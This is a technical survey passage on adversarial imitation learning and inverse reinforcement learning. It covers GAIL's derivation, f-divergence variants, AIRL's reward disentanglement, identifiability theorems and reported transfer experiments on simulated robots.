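$$\min_\pi\ \psi^*(\rho_E-\rho_\pi) - H(\pi),\qquad\text{where}\quad \psi^*(x)=\max_r\big[\langle x,r\rangle-\psi(r)\big].$$

The function $\psi^*$ is the convex conjugate of $\psi$. For a given learner, its value is the largest difference between the expert's and the learner's expected returns under any reward function, after subtracting the penalty $\psi$ assigns to that function. This value serves as the distance between the two occupancy measures, though it need not be a distance in the strict sense. If $\psi$ penalises many reward functions only lightly, almost any difference between the learner and the expert will increase the distance. If it penalises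 all but a few heavily, the learner can differ from the expert in some ways without increasing the distance.

The proof rests on a single function,

$$L(\rho,r) = \langle\rho_E-\rho,\,r\rangle - \psi(r) - H(\rho).$$

IRL finds the reward that maximises $\min_\rho L$, and the matching problem finds the occupancy measure that minimises $\max_r L$. An occupancy measure is valid if the visits to each state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. These conditions are linear, so the valid measures form a convex set. Since $L$ is convex in $\rho$ and concave in $r$, the order of the minimum and the maximum does not matter, and the two solutions together form a saddle point. The matching solution therefore also minimises $L$ with the reward fixed at IRL's answer, which is reinforcement learning on that reward. Entropy is strictly concave in $\rho$, so there is only one minimiser, and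 reinforcement learning on IRL's reward gives the same policy as matching.

The proof covers finite sets of states and actions and assumes that a best reward exists. One conference reviewer of Ho and Ermon's paper asked for the duality conditions in full, and another could not tell whether the theory applies to the continuous tasks in the experiments.

With a constant penalty, the matching problem is to maximise entropy subject to $\rho(s,a)=\rho_E(s,a)$ for every pair. Classical IRL solves this problem by dual ascent, with each reward $r(s,a)$ as the Lagrange multiplier for one constraint. After fully solving the RL problem for the current rewards, it changes each $r(s,a)$ in proportion to $\rho_E(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)$, which is the maximum-entropy IRL gradient for a reward with one parameter per pair.

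Economists use the same nesting. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the nested fixed-point algorithm from 1987, which must solve for values on a grid of states every time it updates the reward. With ten grid points per dimension, a simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables would already need 100 billion grid points.

The matching form optimizes the reward in the inner loop and the policy in the outer loop. Finding the best reward for a fixed policy requires only recorded samples, so the inner loop doesn't need the computationally intensive reinforcement-learning step used in dual ascent.

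### Which penalty gives which distance

| Penalty $\psi(r)$ | Distance that the policy minimises |
|---|---|
| Constant | Zero for identical occupancy measures, infinite otherwise |
| Zero if $r=w\cdot\phi$ with $w$ of length at most 1, infinite otherwise | $\lVert\mu_E-\mu(\pi)\rVert$, the gap in feature expectations |
| Zero if $r$ is a weighted average of the features, infinite otherwise | The learner's largest shortfall on any single feature |
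| $\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r-\log(1-e^{-r})]$ for positive $r$, infinite otherwise | Jensen-Shannon divergence, up to a constant |

Exact matching is useless in large environments because it would prevent the learner from visiting any state-action pair missing from the demonstrations, and a finite set of demonstrations leaves out most pairs.

The second penalty gives Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, and the third gives a game-theoretic variant. Both scale well, and Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016) had already removed the inner loop for both in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*. For a fixed policy, the best linear reward has a closed form, with weights that point from the learner's feature expectations towards the expert's. Their algorithm computes this reward, improves the policy slightly and repeats. It trained neural-network policies on tasks with more than 600 continuous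 observations, but it can imitate only what the chosen features capture.

GAIL's penalty allows any positive reward. Substituting it into the conjugate cancels the expert's linear term and leaves

$$\psi^*(\rho_E-\rho_\pi) = \max_{r>0}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log(1-e^{-r})\big] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[r].$$

Now let $r=-\log(1-D)$, with $D$ between 0 and 1. Then $1-e^{-r}=D$, and the expression becomes

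$$\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1-D(s,a))],$$

which is the usual objective for a classifier that separates expert samples from learner samples. (Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round.) So the search for the most revealing reward has turned into ordinary classifier training.

As in any GAN, the best discriminator is $D^*=\rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, showed that the objective then equals

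$$-\log 4 + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_E\,\|\,m) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(\rho_E+\rho_\pi).$$

This requires occupancy measures that sum to 1, so each must be multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Ho and Ermon call the sum of the two KL terms the Jensen-Shannon divergence; Goodfellow and colleagues use that name for half the sum. The sum is zero only when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, $\log 4\approx 1.39$, when they do not overlap. In the two-room flat, the expert who switches rooms at every step and the learner who mostly waits in the hall have the same kitchen total, so feature matching treats them as equal, but the sum of their KL terms is 1.21.

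### One state, two actions

Suppose there is one state and one decision. The expert picks the first action with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, while the learner picks each with probability 0.5. The best discriminator outputs $0.8/1.3\approx 0.615$ for the first action and $0.2/0.7\approx 0.286$ for the second. The average distribution $m$ gives the two actions probabilities 0.65 and 0.35. The two KL terms are 0.054 and 0.047, and the divergence is their sum, about 0.101.

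The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is 0.96 for the first action and 0.34 for the second, so the learner should choose the first more often. How much more depends on the size of the policy step:

| Learner's probabilities | Best $D$ for each action | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.615, 0.286 | 0.101 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.571, 0.333 | 0.048 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.444, 1 | 0.150 |

Optimising the policy fully against the first discriminator would give the result in the last row. With rewards fixed at 0.96 and 0.34 and no entropy bonus, the optimal policy always takes the first action, so the learner ends up further from the expert than it started. The rewards show which way to improve the current policy, but they are out of date once the policy has moved far. In this game, an inner loop that solves the reinforcement-learning problem completely is therefore slow, and it is also harmful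 unless the discriminator changes slowly too.

When the policy matches the expert perfectly, $D$ is 0.5 for both actions and both rewards equal $\log 2$, so the expert's reward can't be recovered from the final discriminator.

### The algorithm

GAIL uses neural networks for the policy $\pi_\theta$ and the discriminator $D_w$, and alternates between them:

```
choose initial policy parameters θ and discriminator parameters w
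repeat
    run π_θ in the environment and record a batch of trajectories
    take one gradient step on w to increase
        average of log D_w over the demonstrations
        + average of log(1 − D_w) over the learner's batch
    give each step in the learner's batch the reward −log(1 − D_w(s,a))
    take one trust-region step on θ to increase
        expected return + λ × entropy
until the step budget runs out
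```

The policy step can treat the discriminator $D$ as fixed because, at the discriminator's optimum, a small change in $D$ does not affect the objective to first order. A single gradient step reaches that optimum only approximately. Goodfellow and colleagues also stopped short of the optimum in their work on images, because training the discriminator to completion each time would be too slow and would overfit a finite dataset. This does not guarantee that alternating the two steps converges.

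The policy step adds up discounted rewards along each trajectory, so an action that leads back to familiar states can earn credit even if the discriminator gives the action itself a low score.

Trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits how far the policy moves. Ho and colleagues explain the reasoning. Let $\tilde\eta(\pi)$ be an estimate of a new policy's return that scores its actions on the states the old policy $\pi_0$ visited. The estimate is reliable only for similar policies, and the true return is at least

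$$\tilde\eta(\pi) - \frac{2\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s)\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest amount by which any single action beats or falls short of the old policy's average. Raising this lower bound guarantees an improvement. At $\gamma=0.995$, the value in the GAIL experiments, the fraction is about $80{,}000\,\epsilon$, which would permit only tiny steps. TRPO instead maximises $\tilde\eta$ subject to a fixed limit on the KL divergence averaged over visited states. It gives up the strict guarantee but still keeps noisy gradients from throwing the policy far off course.

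### Nine control tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on three classic problems (balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum, and driving an underpowered car up a hill) and six simulated robots. The experts were policies trained with TRPO on the true reward, and each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. The baselines were behavioural cloning and the two linear methods of Ho, Gupta and Ermon (feature matching and the game-theoretic variant). All methods used the same policy network, and the two linear methods interacted with the environment as much as GAIL did.

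The table gives average returns with the smallest set of demonstrations for each robot.

| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | Cloning | Feature matching | Game-theoretic | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| Walker | 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
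| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |
| Reacher | 4 | −4.1 | −11.0 | not tested | not tested | −67.2 |

On the first five robots, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance, on a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the expert scores 100%. The lowest average in the full results is 72%, for Ant with 18 demonstrations. The Humanoid result is the most impressive because that robot has 376 observation variables and 17 continuous controls. GAIL matched the expert with every dataset size, while cloning reached only 59% with 240 demonstrations. GAIL's averages are slightly above the expert's, but the expert's return varied by about 1,750 from run to run, so the difference means little.

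On Reacher, by contrast, where a two-joint arm moves its tip to a target, cloning was already fairly close to the expert with four demonstrations, while GAIL's average score was worse than the random policy's −43. An entropy bonus of $\lambda=10^{-3}$ improved GAIL's score to −32. With 18 demonstrations and a bonus, the two methods were about equal. Every other task used $\lambda=0$, so most of the results did not use the entropy term that is central to the theory.

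On the classic problems, cloning needed more demonstrations than the other methods. With a single demonstration it scored 72 on the pole task, where GAIL and both linear methods reached the expert's 200. It was also well behind GAIL on the pendulum (−131 against −77) and the car (−137 against −102). Feature matching came closer to GAIL. Ho and Ermon write that GAIL always did better than the baselines on these problems, but in their results feature matching scored slightly higher on the car problem at three of the four dataset sizes. For the five larger robots, each figure comes from 50 test runs of a single trained policy, so it does not show how much the result would change with another random initialisation, a concern one reviewer raised. The gaps between GAIL and cloning on HalfCheetah and Humanoid are so large that chance is still an unlikely explanation.

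GAIL reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but it still requires many environment steps. Training used 25 million steps for HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, and 75 million for Humanoid. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that this is comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true reward. Nested IRL needs far more, because it repeats a training run of that size for every reward update. But 75 million steps on a physical robot at 10 steps a second would take about 12 weeks, and a reviewer called this need for data the major limitation of the approach. Ho and Ermon suggested initialising the policy by cloning, which requires no environment steps, but did not test it.

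### Other divergences

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is one member of a family, the $f$-divergences:

$$D_f(\rho_E\,\|\,\rho_\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,f\!\left(\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}\right),$$

with $f$ convex and $f(1)=0$. The forward KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_E\|\rho_\pi)$, has $f(u)=u\log u$. The reverse KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_\pi\|\rho_E)$, has $f(u)=-\log u$. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, turned the general case into an algorithm called f-MAX. It trains a function $T(s,a)$ to maximise

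$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[T] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[f^*(T)],$$

whose maximum is the divergence, and then uses $f^*(T)$ as the policy's reward. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence, this reward is GAIL's minus a constant. The penalty $\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r+f^*(-r)]$ places f-MAX inside Ho and Ermon's framework, apart from the entropy term.

If the policy can match the expert exactly, all these divergences have the same minimum. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) points out that exact matching is often impossible, for example because the policy's actions follow a single Gaussian in each state, and that the choice of divergence then has a large effect.

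Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, give the example of a racing driver who passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time. A single Gaussian fitted to both can steer straight into the obstacle. Their simplest test reduces this to three actions, of which the expert uses two equally often and never uses the third. The learner may either commit to one action or spread its choices over all three. If spreading means 30%, 30% and 40% on the action the expert avoids, the definitions give:

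| Learner | Forward KL | Jensen-Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes one of the expert's actions | infinite | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Spreads 30%, 30%, 40% | 0.51 | 0.33 | infinite |

Forward KL penalises the learner for leaving out anything the expert does. Reverse KL penalises it for doing anything the expert doesn't, which makes it safer near an obstacle. The Jensen-Shannon divergence can favour either policy, and in this example it switches to the safe one if spreading puts 80% of the probability, rather than 40%, on the action the expert avoids. Ke and colleagues confirmed the pattern in this problem and in a nine-cell gridworld. Their robot simulations are weaker evidence, because the experts there had only one style of behaviour and training got stuck until the researchers added the true reward with a weight of 0.2.

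Each divergence also gives the learner a different reward. The log-ratio $\ell=\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$ is the log-odds $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ of the best discriminator. In the two-action example, $\ell$ is 0.47 for the first action, which the learner underuses, and −0.92 for the second.

| Method | Reward | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL (Jensen-Shannon) | $-\log(1-D)=\log(1+e^{\ell})$ | 0.96 | 0.34 |
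| Common GAIL variant | $\log D$ | −0.49 | −1.25 |
| AIRL (reverse KL) | $\ell$ | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| FAIRL (aimed at forward KL) | $-\ell e^{\ell}$ | −0.75 | 0.37 |

The variant in the second row corresponds to Goodfellow and colleagues' advice for images. Early in training, $D$ is close to zero for nearly every generated sample, so $-\log(1-D)$ barely distinguishes bad samples from very bad ones, whereas $\log D$ still does. Ghasemipour and colleagues treat $\log D$ as GAIL's reward, so their description of GAIL as purely a punishment for overused actions applies to this variant but not to Ho and Ermon's reward, which is always positive. AIRL, the method of Fu, Luo and Levine, trains its policy on the log-odds, which Ghasemipour and colleagues showed amounts to minimising the reverse KL divergence.

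FAIRL is their attempt to minimise the forward KL divergence. The f-MAX recipe would use $\rho_E/\rho_\pi$ as the reward, but they rejected it because its average under the learner is always 1, which they took to mean it gives no training signal. FAIRL's reward instead has an average equal to minus the forward KL divergence. However, a policy step holds the reward fixed and responds to differences in reward between actions, not to the average. In the example, the rejected reward is 1.6 for the first action and 0.4 for the second, which correctly favours the first. FAIRL's reward favours the second, so it would push this learner away from the expert.

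FAIRL still did well in Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiments on four simulated robots. With four demonstrations on HalfCheetah, cloning scored −62, AIRL 8,043 and FAIRL 7,924, and both adversarial methods also clearly beat cloning on the other three robots. Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that adversarial methods do better mainly because they match the states the expert visits, not because of the direction of the KL divergence. The method of Ross and colleagues, in which the expert labels states that the learner reaches, also supports the claim about matching states, because it performed about as well as the adversarial methods with 32 demonstrations. The claim about the KL direction is doubtful if FAIRL does not reliably minimise the forward KL divergence. The cloning baseline also looks weak, because its score on Walker fell from 1,804 to 726 as the demonstrations increased from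 4 to 32.

FAIRL did worse in a later comparison by Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, which changed only the reward formula. With ten demonstrations per task and 16 random seeds, FAIRL did poorly on both simulated robots and small arcade games. AIRL was slightly better than GAIL on the robots but poor on the games, as was the $\log D$ variant. AIRL and the $\log D$ variant both give mostly negative rewards, so an agent can gain by ending the game early.

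Chirra and colleagues then had a language model propose and combine reward formulas, and tested 200 of them on one game in three hours. The winner was

$$r(\ell) = \tfrac12\,\sigma(\ell)\,\big[\tanh(\ell)+1\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. It stays between 0 and 1 and is nearly zero for near-random behaviour. At $\ell=-2$ it pays 0.002, while GAIL still pays 0.13. On the game used for the search, it raised the normalised return by 12.5% over GAIL, and it also beat GAIL on the other games. The advantage depends on the discriminator's settings, since GAIL was better under two of the five ways of regularising it. The formula corresponds to no $f$-divergence, so the matching theory offers no guarantee for it.

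Matching can also use a discrepancy other than an $f$-divergence. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the choice of discrepancy as the central decision once imitation is framed as matching, and proposes optimal transport, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 1.39 whenever the two distributions do not overlap, whether the learner misses the expert's path by a centimetre or a metre, but a transport distance is smaller for the nearer miss.

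## Can adversarial training recover a reward that works in a new environment?

Matching the expert's occupancy measure, whichever distance is used, reproduces the expert's behaviour. That is enough if the learner will work in the same environment as the expert. But if someone moves a wall, or a robot loses the use of a leg, the old behaviour may be useless, and the learner has to know what the expert was trying to achieve. GAIL's discriminator cannot provide this because it ends up at one half for every state and action. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), introduced by Fu and colleagues, keeps GAIL's training loop but builds the discriminator around a function that still carries information when training ends.

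### A discriminator that contains the policy

The trajectory-level discriminator of Finn, Christiano and colleagues compares the exponentiated reward of a whole trajectory with the learner's probability of producing it. AIRL makes the same comparison one step at a time:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a|s)},\qquad \log\frac{D}{1-D}=f(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s).$$

The learner's action probability $\pi(a|s)$ is known, so classifier training adjusts only the function $f$.

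The policy's reward is $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which equals $f-\log\pi$. As in the trajectory-level version, the second term acts as an entropy bonus. (The background section of the paper prints the difference with the opposite sign, which would pay the learner for behaving unlike the expert. The algorithm and the appendix have the correct sign.)

For a fixed learner, the best discriminator has log-odds $\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$. Write each occupancy measure as a state frequency $d(s)$ times an action probability, and set the two expressions for the log-odds equal:

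$$f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a|s)+\log\frac{d_E(s)}{d_\pi(s)}.$$

The second term corrects for the learner visiting the wrong states. It vanishes once the learner matches the expert, leaving $f$ equal to the log of the expert's policy. For a soft-optimal expert, $\log\pi_E=Q-V$, which is the action's advantage, or how far its value lies above or below the soft value of the state. So $f$ still ranks the actions after $D$ has stopped doing so.

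Fu and colleagues also show that the classifier's gradient matches the maximum-entropy IRL gradient with $f$ as the reward, but exactly only when the policy is already soft-optimal for the current $f$. Earlier methods ran the inner loop to guarantee this condition.

### Why an advantage fails after a change

The advantage works as a reward in the training environment because it is the true reward shaped with the value function as the potential. In a new environment, however, it still scores each action by where that action led in the training environment.

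Suppose a robot at state S can go left through state L, which has reward −1, or right through state R, which has reward −2. Both paths end at a goal worth 10. Without discounting, left is worth 9 and right is worth 8, so the advantages at S are 0 and −1. (Using the soft value lowers both by 0.31, so the gap between them stays the same.) The robot has no choice at L or R, so the advantages there are zero. Now suppose someone rebuilds the left path so that it ends in a trap worth 0. An agent trained on the advantages still goes left, because 0 is higher than −1. Training on the true state rewards would make it go right, since the right path is still worth 8 and the left path is now worth −1.

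AIRL therefore splits $f$ into a reward term and a shaping term:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The learned function is $f(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$, where the reward network $g$ receives only the state and $h$ is a free potential. Training pushes $f$ towards the advantage, which is $r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$ when the reward depends only on the state and transitions are deterministic. The two expressions match when $g=r$ and $h=V$. After training, the user keeps $g$ and discards $h$.

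The restriction to states is not sufficient by itself. Consider a reward of 9 at L, 8 at R and 0 at the goal. It also depends only on the state, and it fits the expert's choices equally well:

| Reward used to train the agent | Old building: left, right | New building: left, right | Choice in the new building |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state reward | 9, 8 | −1, 8 | right |
| Advantage | 0, −1 | 0, −1 | left, into the trap |
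| Goal's value moved back to L and R | 9, 8 | 9, 8 | left, into the trap |

Letting the robot also wait in any state before the goal would rule out the last reward. Under that reward, waiting at L would earn another 9 at every step, which is inconsistent with an expert who usually walks straight on. The learner must also have been able to reach the trap in the training environment, because the trap needs a correct value too.

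### The theorems and a gap in them

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. Their condition on the training environment, decomposability, requires every state to be linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The robot that can wait meets this condition because S can lead to S, L or R, which links those three, and L can lead to itself or the goal, which links the goal to them. If the robot can't wait, only L and R are linked.

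The first theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that the dynamics are decomposable. If a learned reward also depends only on the state and gives the same soft-optimal policy, it equals the true reward up to a constant, and it is therefore disentangled for all dynamics. The second theorem is a converse: with a state-only true reward, any learned reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must itself depend only on the state. A further result covers AIRL itself. If outcomes are also certain and training reaches the optimal $f$, then $g$ equals the true reward and $h$ the value function, each up to a constant. (A constant is harmless in an endless discounted task. If the agent can end the episode, a constant per step can change the best behaviour.)

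The proof of the first theorem starts from the fact that two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy differ by $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')|s,a]-\Phi(s)$ for some potential $\Phi$. Neither reward depends on the action, so the expected potential of the next state must be the same for every action in $s$. If transitions are deterministic, all states reachable in one step from $s$ therefore have the same potential. Because the states are linked, this potential is the same for every state, so the two rewards differ only by a constant.

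When outcomes are random, equal averages no longer imply equal potentials. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) uses an example to make a different point, but the example also shows that the theorem can then fail. All states are linked, every action leads to a uniformly random state, and one state has a higher reward than the rest. The soft-optimal expert acts at random because its actions have no effect, and it would do the same under a constant reward. In a building where actions do have an effect, the true reward sends an agent to the high-reward state, but the constant reward does not.

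Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also found decomposability too weak and proposed a replacement. Let $P$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy. They require $P-I$ to have rank one less than the number of states, with a discount factor close to 1. However, the random environment also meets this condition, because $P$ averages over the expert's actions and so doesn't show whether they affect the next state. The proof needs constants to be the only potentials whose expected next value is the same for every action. This means the actions must differ enough in their effects to distinguish all the states.

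### Moved walls and disabled legs

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states, four actions and a reward in only one state. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, even though the recovery theorem assumes deterministic transitions and these were random. The version whose reward could depend on actions recovered an advantage function. Under new transition probabilities, an agent trained on the state-only reward was optimal, while one trained on the advantage function did only slightly better than chance.

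They then learned a reward in one simulated continuous environment and used it to train a new policy in a changed version of that environment. In the first task, a maze, a wall was moved to block the old path to the goal. State-only AIRL was the one method that consistently led agents to the goal. In the second task, the expert was a four-legged robot (the "ant") running forwards, and the new policy was trained on an ant whose two front legs were shrunken and disabled.

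| What the learner used on the disabled ant | Score |
|---|---|
| New policy, true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy, state-only AIRL reward | 130.3 |
| New policy, state-only reward from the trajectory-level method | −43.4 |
| New policy, state-action reward from the trajectory-level method | −44.8 |
| GAIL's old policy, unchanged | −58.8 |

With the AIRL reward, the ant learned to turn towards the goal direction and crawl on its hind legs. Its score was 41% of the score with the true reward, so the learned reward captured the aim but was a worse training signal. The comparison with GAIL is uneven because GAIL's policy was not retrained with the new body. AIRL with a state-action reward is a fairer control because it had the same retraining, and it did not get the ant moving forwards either. Still, there were only two tasks, both with simple aims, and the reward term in the continuous tasks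 was linear, which may have suited them.

Without any change of environment, AIRL and GAIL are nearly tied. Each method had 50 demonstrations, and the scores are averages over five runs:

| Task | Expert | GAIL | AIRL | AIRL, state-only | Trajectory-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −179.6 | −226.0 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −261.5 |
| Ant | 1,537.9 | 1,358.7 | 1,238.6 | 1,089.3 | 460.6 |
| Swimmer | 141.1 | 140.2 | 139.1 | 136.4 | −10.6 |
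| HalfCheetah | 1,811.2 | 1,642.8 | 1,839.8 | 891.9 | −670.7 |

Learning a reward as well as a policy therefore did little to reduce the return here. Restricting that reward to states reduced the return more, by roughly half on HalfCheetah. A state-only reward cannot directly favor or penalize actions, such as those that waste effort. The trajectory-level method was close to the others only on the pendulum, and Fu and colleagues report that its discriminator overfitted easily and gave the policy a poor signal.

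### How much behaviour can reveal

Some of this ambiguity would remain with unlimited demonstrations and perfect training. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much for soft-optimal experts. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function $v$ of the state. There is exactly one reward for which that policy is soft-optimal and $v$ is its soft value:

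$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')].$$

Knowing the policy exactly fixes the first term but leaves $v$ free. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ numbers and the policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent constraints on them, so $n$ degrees of freedom remain. In the two-room flat, two of the four remain. Rearranging AIRL's split gives the same formula, with $g$ as the reward and $h$ as $v$. If $g$ may depend on actions, every choice of $h$ is consistent with the policy.

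The scale of the reward, however, is no longer ambiguous, as long as we know how strongly the expert weighs entropy. When that weight is fixed, scaling up the reward makes the expert choose its best actions with higher probability, so we can infer the scale from its action probabilities.

Cao and colleagues also proved that observing expert policies for the same reward in two environments, with different dynamics or discount factors, usually determines the reward up to a constant. The log-ratio of the two policies gives $nk$ linear equations for the $2n$ unknown values. The method fails if the environments are too alike. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as the case where one non-trivial potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same shaped reward.

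In the flat, locking the kitchen door is enough to distinguish the original reward from the shaped one, which gives 9 for moving out of the hall. With the door open, a soft-optimal agent behaves identically under both rewards and chooses the kitchen at 71% of steps. When the door is locked, "stay" and "move" have the same result, so only the immediate reward matters. An agent in the hall with the original reward then picks each action half the time, whereas one with the shaped reward tries the door more than 99.9% of the time. Changing the discount factor also distinguishes the rewards. With the door open and a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, the agent chooses the kitchen at 62% of steps under the original reward and 99% under the shaped one.

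With real data, the two environments must also differ enough, because, as Cao and colleagues note, nearly degenerate equations magnify errors in the estimated policies and transition probabilities.

One environment can be enough if the task ends after a known number of steps and the reward does not change over time. With one step left, an expert in the hall has no reason to prefer either action under the original reward, but under the shaped reward it would still move to collect the 9. Kim and colleagues proved that in deterministic environments where every state-action pair can lead to every other, the reward is identifiable up to a constant, given a long enough deadline, if and only if the cycle lengths have no common divisor above 1. The reward is not identifiable if, for example, every route alternates between two groups of states, because adding $c$ to the rewards in one group and subtracting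 $c/\gamma$ from those in the other leaves behaviour unchanged.

A single state where the agent can stay put satisfies the condition on cycles, so Kim and colleagues advise a neuroscientist inferring what mice value in a maze to let the mice stand still. Cao and colleagues extended the result to actions with random outcomes, provided that the final reward is known and the available action sequences produce sufficiently varied visits to the states. Both results require the expert's policy at each time step separately, which takes many repeated episodes to estimate. AIRL does not use this information, because it fits one policy and one reward to all time steps.

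Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. They allow the reward to vary over time, so the deadline no longer helps identify it. For fixed dynamics and a fixed starting distribution, two rewards then give the same soft-optimal trajectories if and only if they differ by shaping, ignoring state-action pairs that the agent reaches with probability zero.

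Their paper is mainly about statistical rates, but it also examines the reward $\log\pi$, which is the case $v=0$ in the formula above. They call this reward myopic because an agent can optimise it without looking ahead. They prove that fitting a reward of this form by maximum-entropy IRL is equivalent to behavioural cloning. An unrestricted AIRL reward converges to the same function, so at the optimum it contains no more information than a cloned policy. This is consistent with its failure in the maze, where new agents trained on it followed the old path.

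### Training a fresh agent on the frozen reward

These theorems describe rewards at the optimum, which adversarial training may never reach. A useful check is to freeze the learned reward and use it to train a new policy from scratch in the same environment. Shaping cannot cause a failure in this test, because the dynamics have not changed.

The rewards can also fail because joint training only requires them to separate the expert from the current learner. Once the learner stops making an early mistake, new batches contain no examples of it, and the reward may stop penalising it. A new agent starts out making those same mistakes. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that rewards from the end of training are "difficult to optimize from scratch". To reduce the problem, they trained the discriminator on learner samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one.

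*Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward* (Glazer, Navon and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a simulated robot arm. The reward had a known part for the task, such as reaching around a wall, and an unknown "common-sense" part about how to move. The unknown part rewarded a hand speed of 0.8 in one version and motor commands of a certain size in another. AIRL-style training on 60,000 expert trajectories produced a learner that moved as intended. A new agent trained on the frozen reward did not, even with the same task and target position.

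The learned speed reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one. This is weaker evidence than the failed retraining, since a shaped reward can correlate poorly with the original and still train an agent correctly. The failure doesn't contradict the AIRL theorems, because both hidden rewards depended on more than the current state.

More varied training solved most of the problem. With experts for five target positions in one task, the reward transferred to new positions in that task, where agents reached 82% to 93% of the intended speed. On other tasks they reached 20% to 50%. For comparison, an agent trained with no common-sense reward at all reached about 40% on a separate test task. Glazer and colleagues then trained one shared reward on six tasks with five targets each and tested it on an unseen task:

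| Agent on the unseen task | Average speed | Average command size |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, true common-sense reward | 0.81 | 2.95 |
| Learned common-sense reward | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| Task reward only | 0.32 | 1.57 |

The correlation with the true speed reward rose to 0.88. Glazer and colleagues attribute the improvement to the discriminator having to work across tasks, so that it cannot rely on features of a single one. If the dynamics had stayed the same, a new task reward could not have exposed shaping. But the tasks also involve different objects, so the dynamics varied too, and the experiment does not separate the effect of changing the task from the effect of changing the dynamics.

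Zhang and colleagues report much better results with AIRL, which they attribute to the choice of algorithm for training the policy. Later studies had often replaced the original trust-region method with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data and has its own entropy bonus. SAC helped AIRL imitate faster and better, especially with several policy updates per discriminator update, but the rewards transferred poorly. Zhang and colleagues instead learned the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a relative of the trust-region method, and used SAC only to train the new agent. In three maze transfers and two with altered ants, the new agent performed almost as well as one trained on the true reward.

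They also froze the reward at six points late in training, and new agents did consistently well with all of them. This is direct evidence that an AIRL reward can be useful to policies other than the one it was trained with. Glazer and colleagues used SAC while learning their rewards, so their failure fits this pattern, although they also used different tasks and did not restrict the reward to states.

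The theoretical explanation is less convincing than the experiments. Zhang and colleagues show that SAC leaves a term in the reward that depends on the policy, and hence on the old dynamics. But their derivation assumes that the learner's objective includes an entropy bonus and the expert's does not. If both objectives weight entropy equally, the policy-dependent term disappears. A simpler possible explanation is that AIRL's policy reward already contains $-\log\pi$, so an optimiser with its own entropy bonus counts entropy twice.

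### Learning a reward that stays fixed

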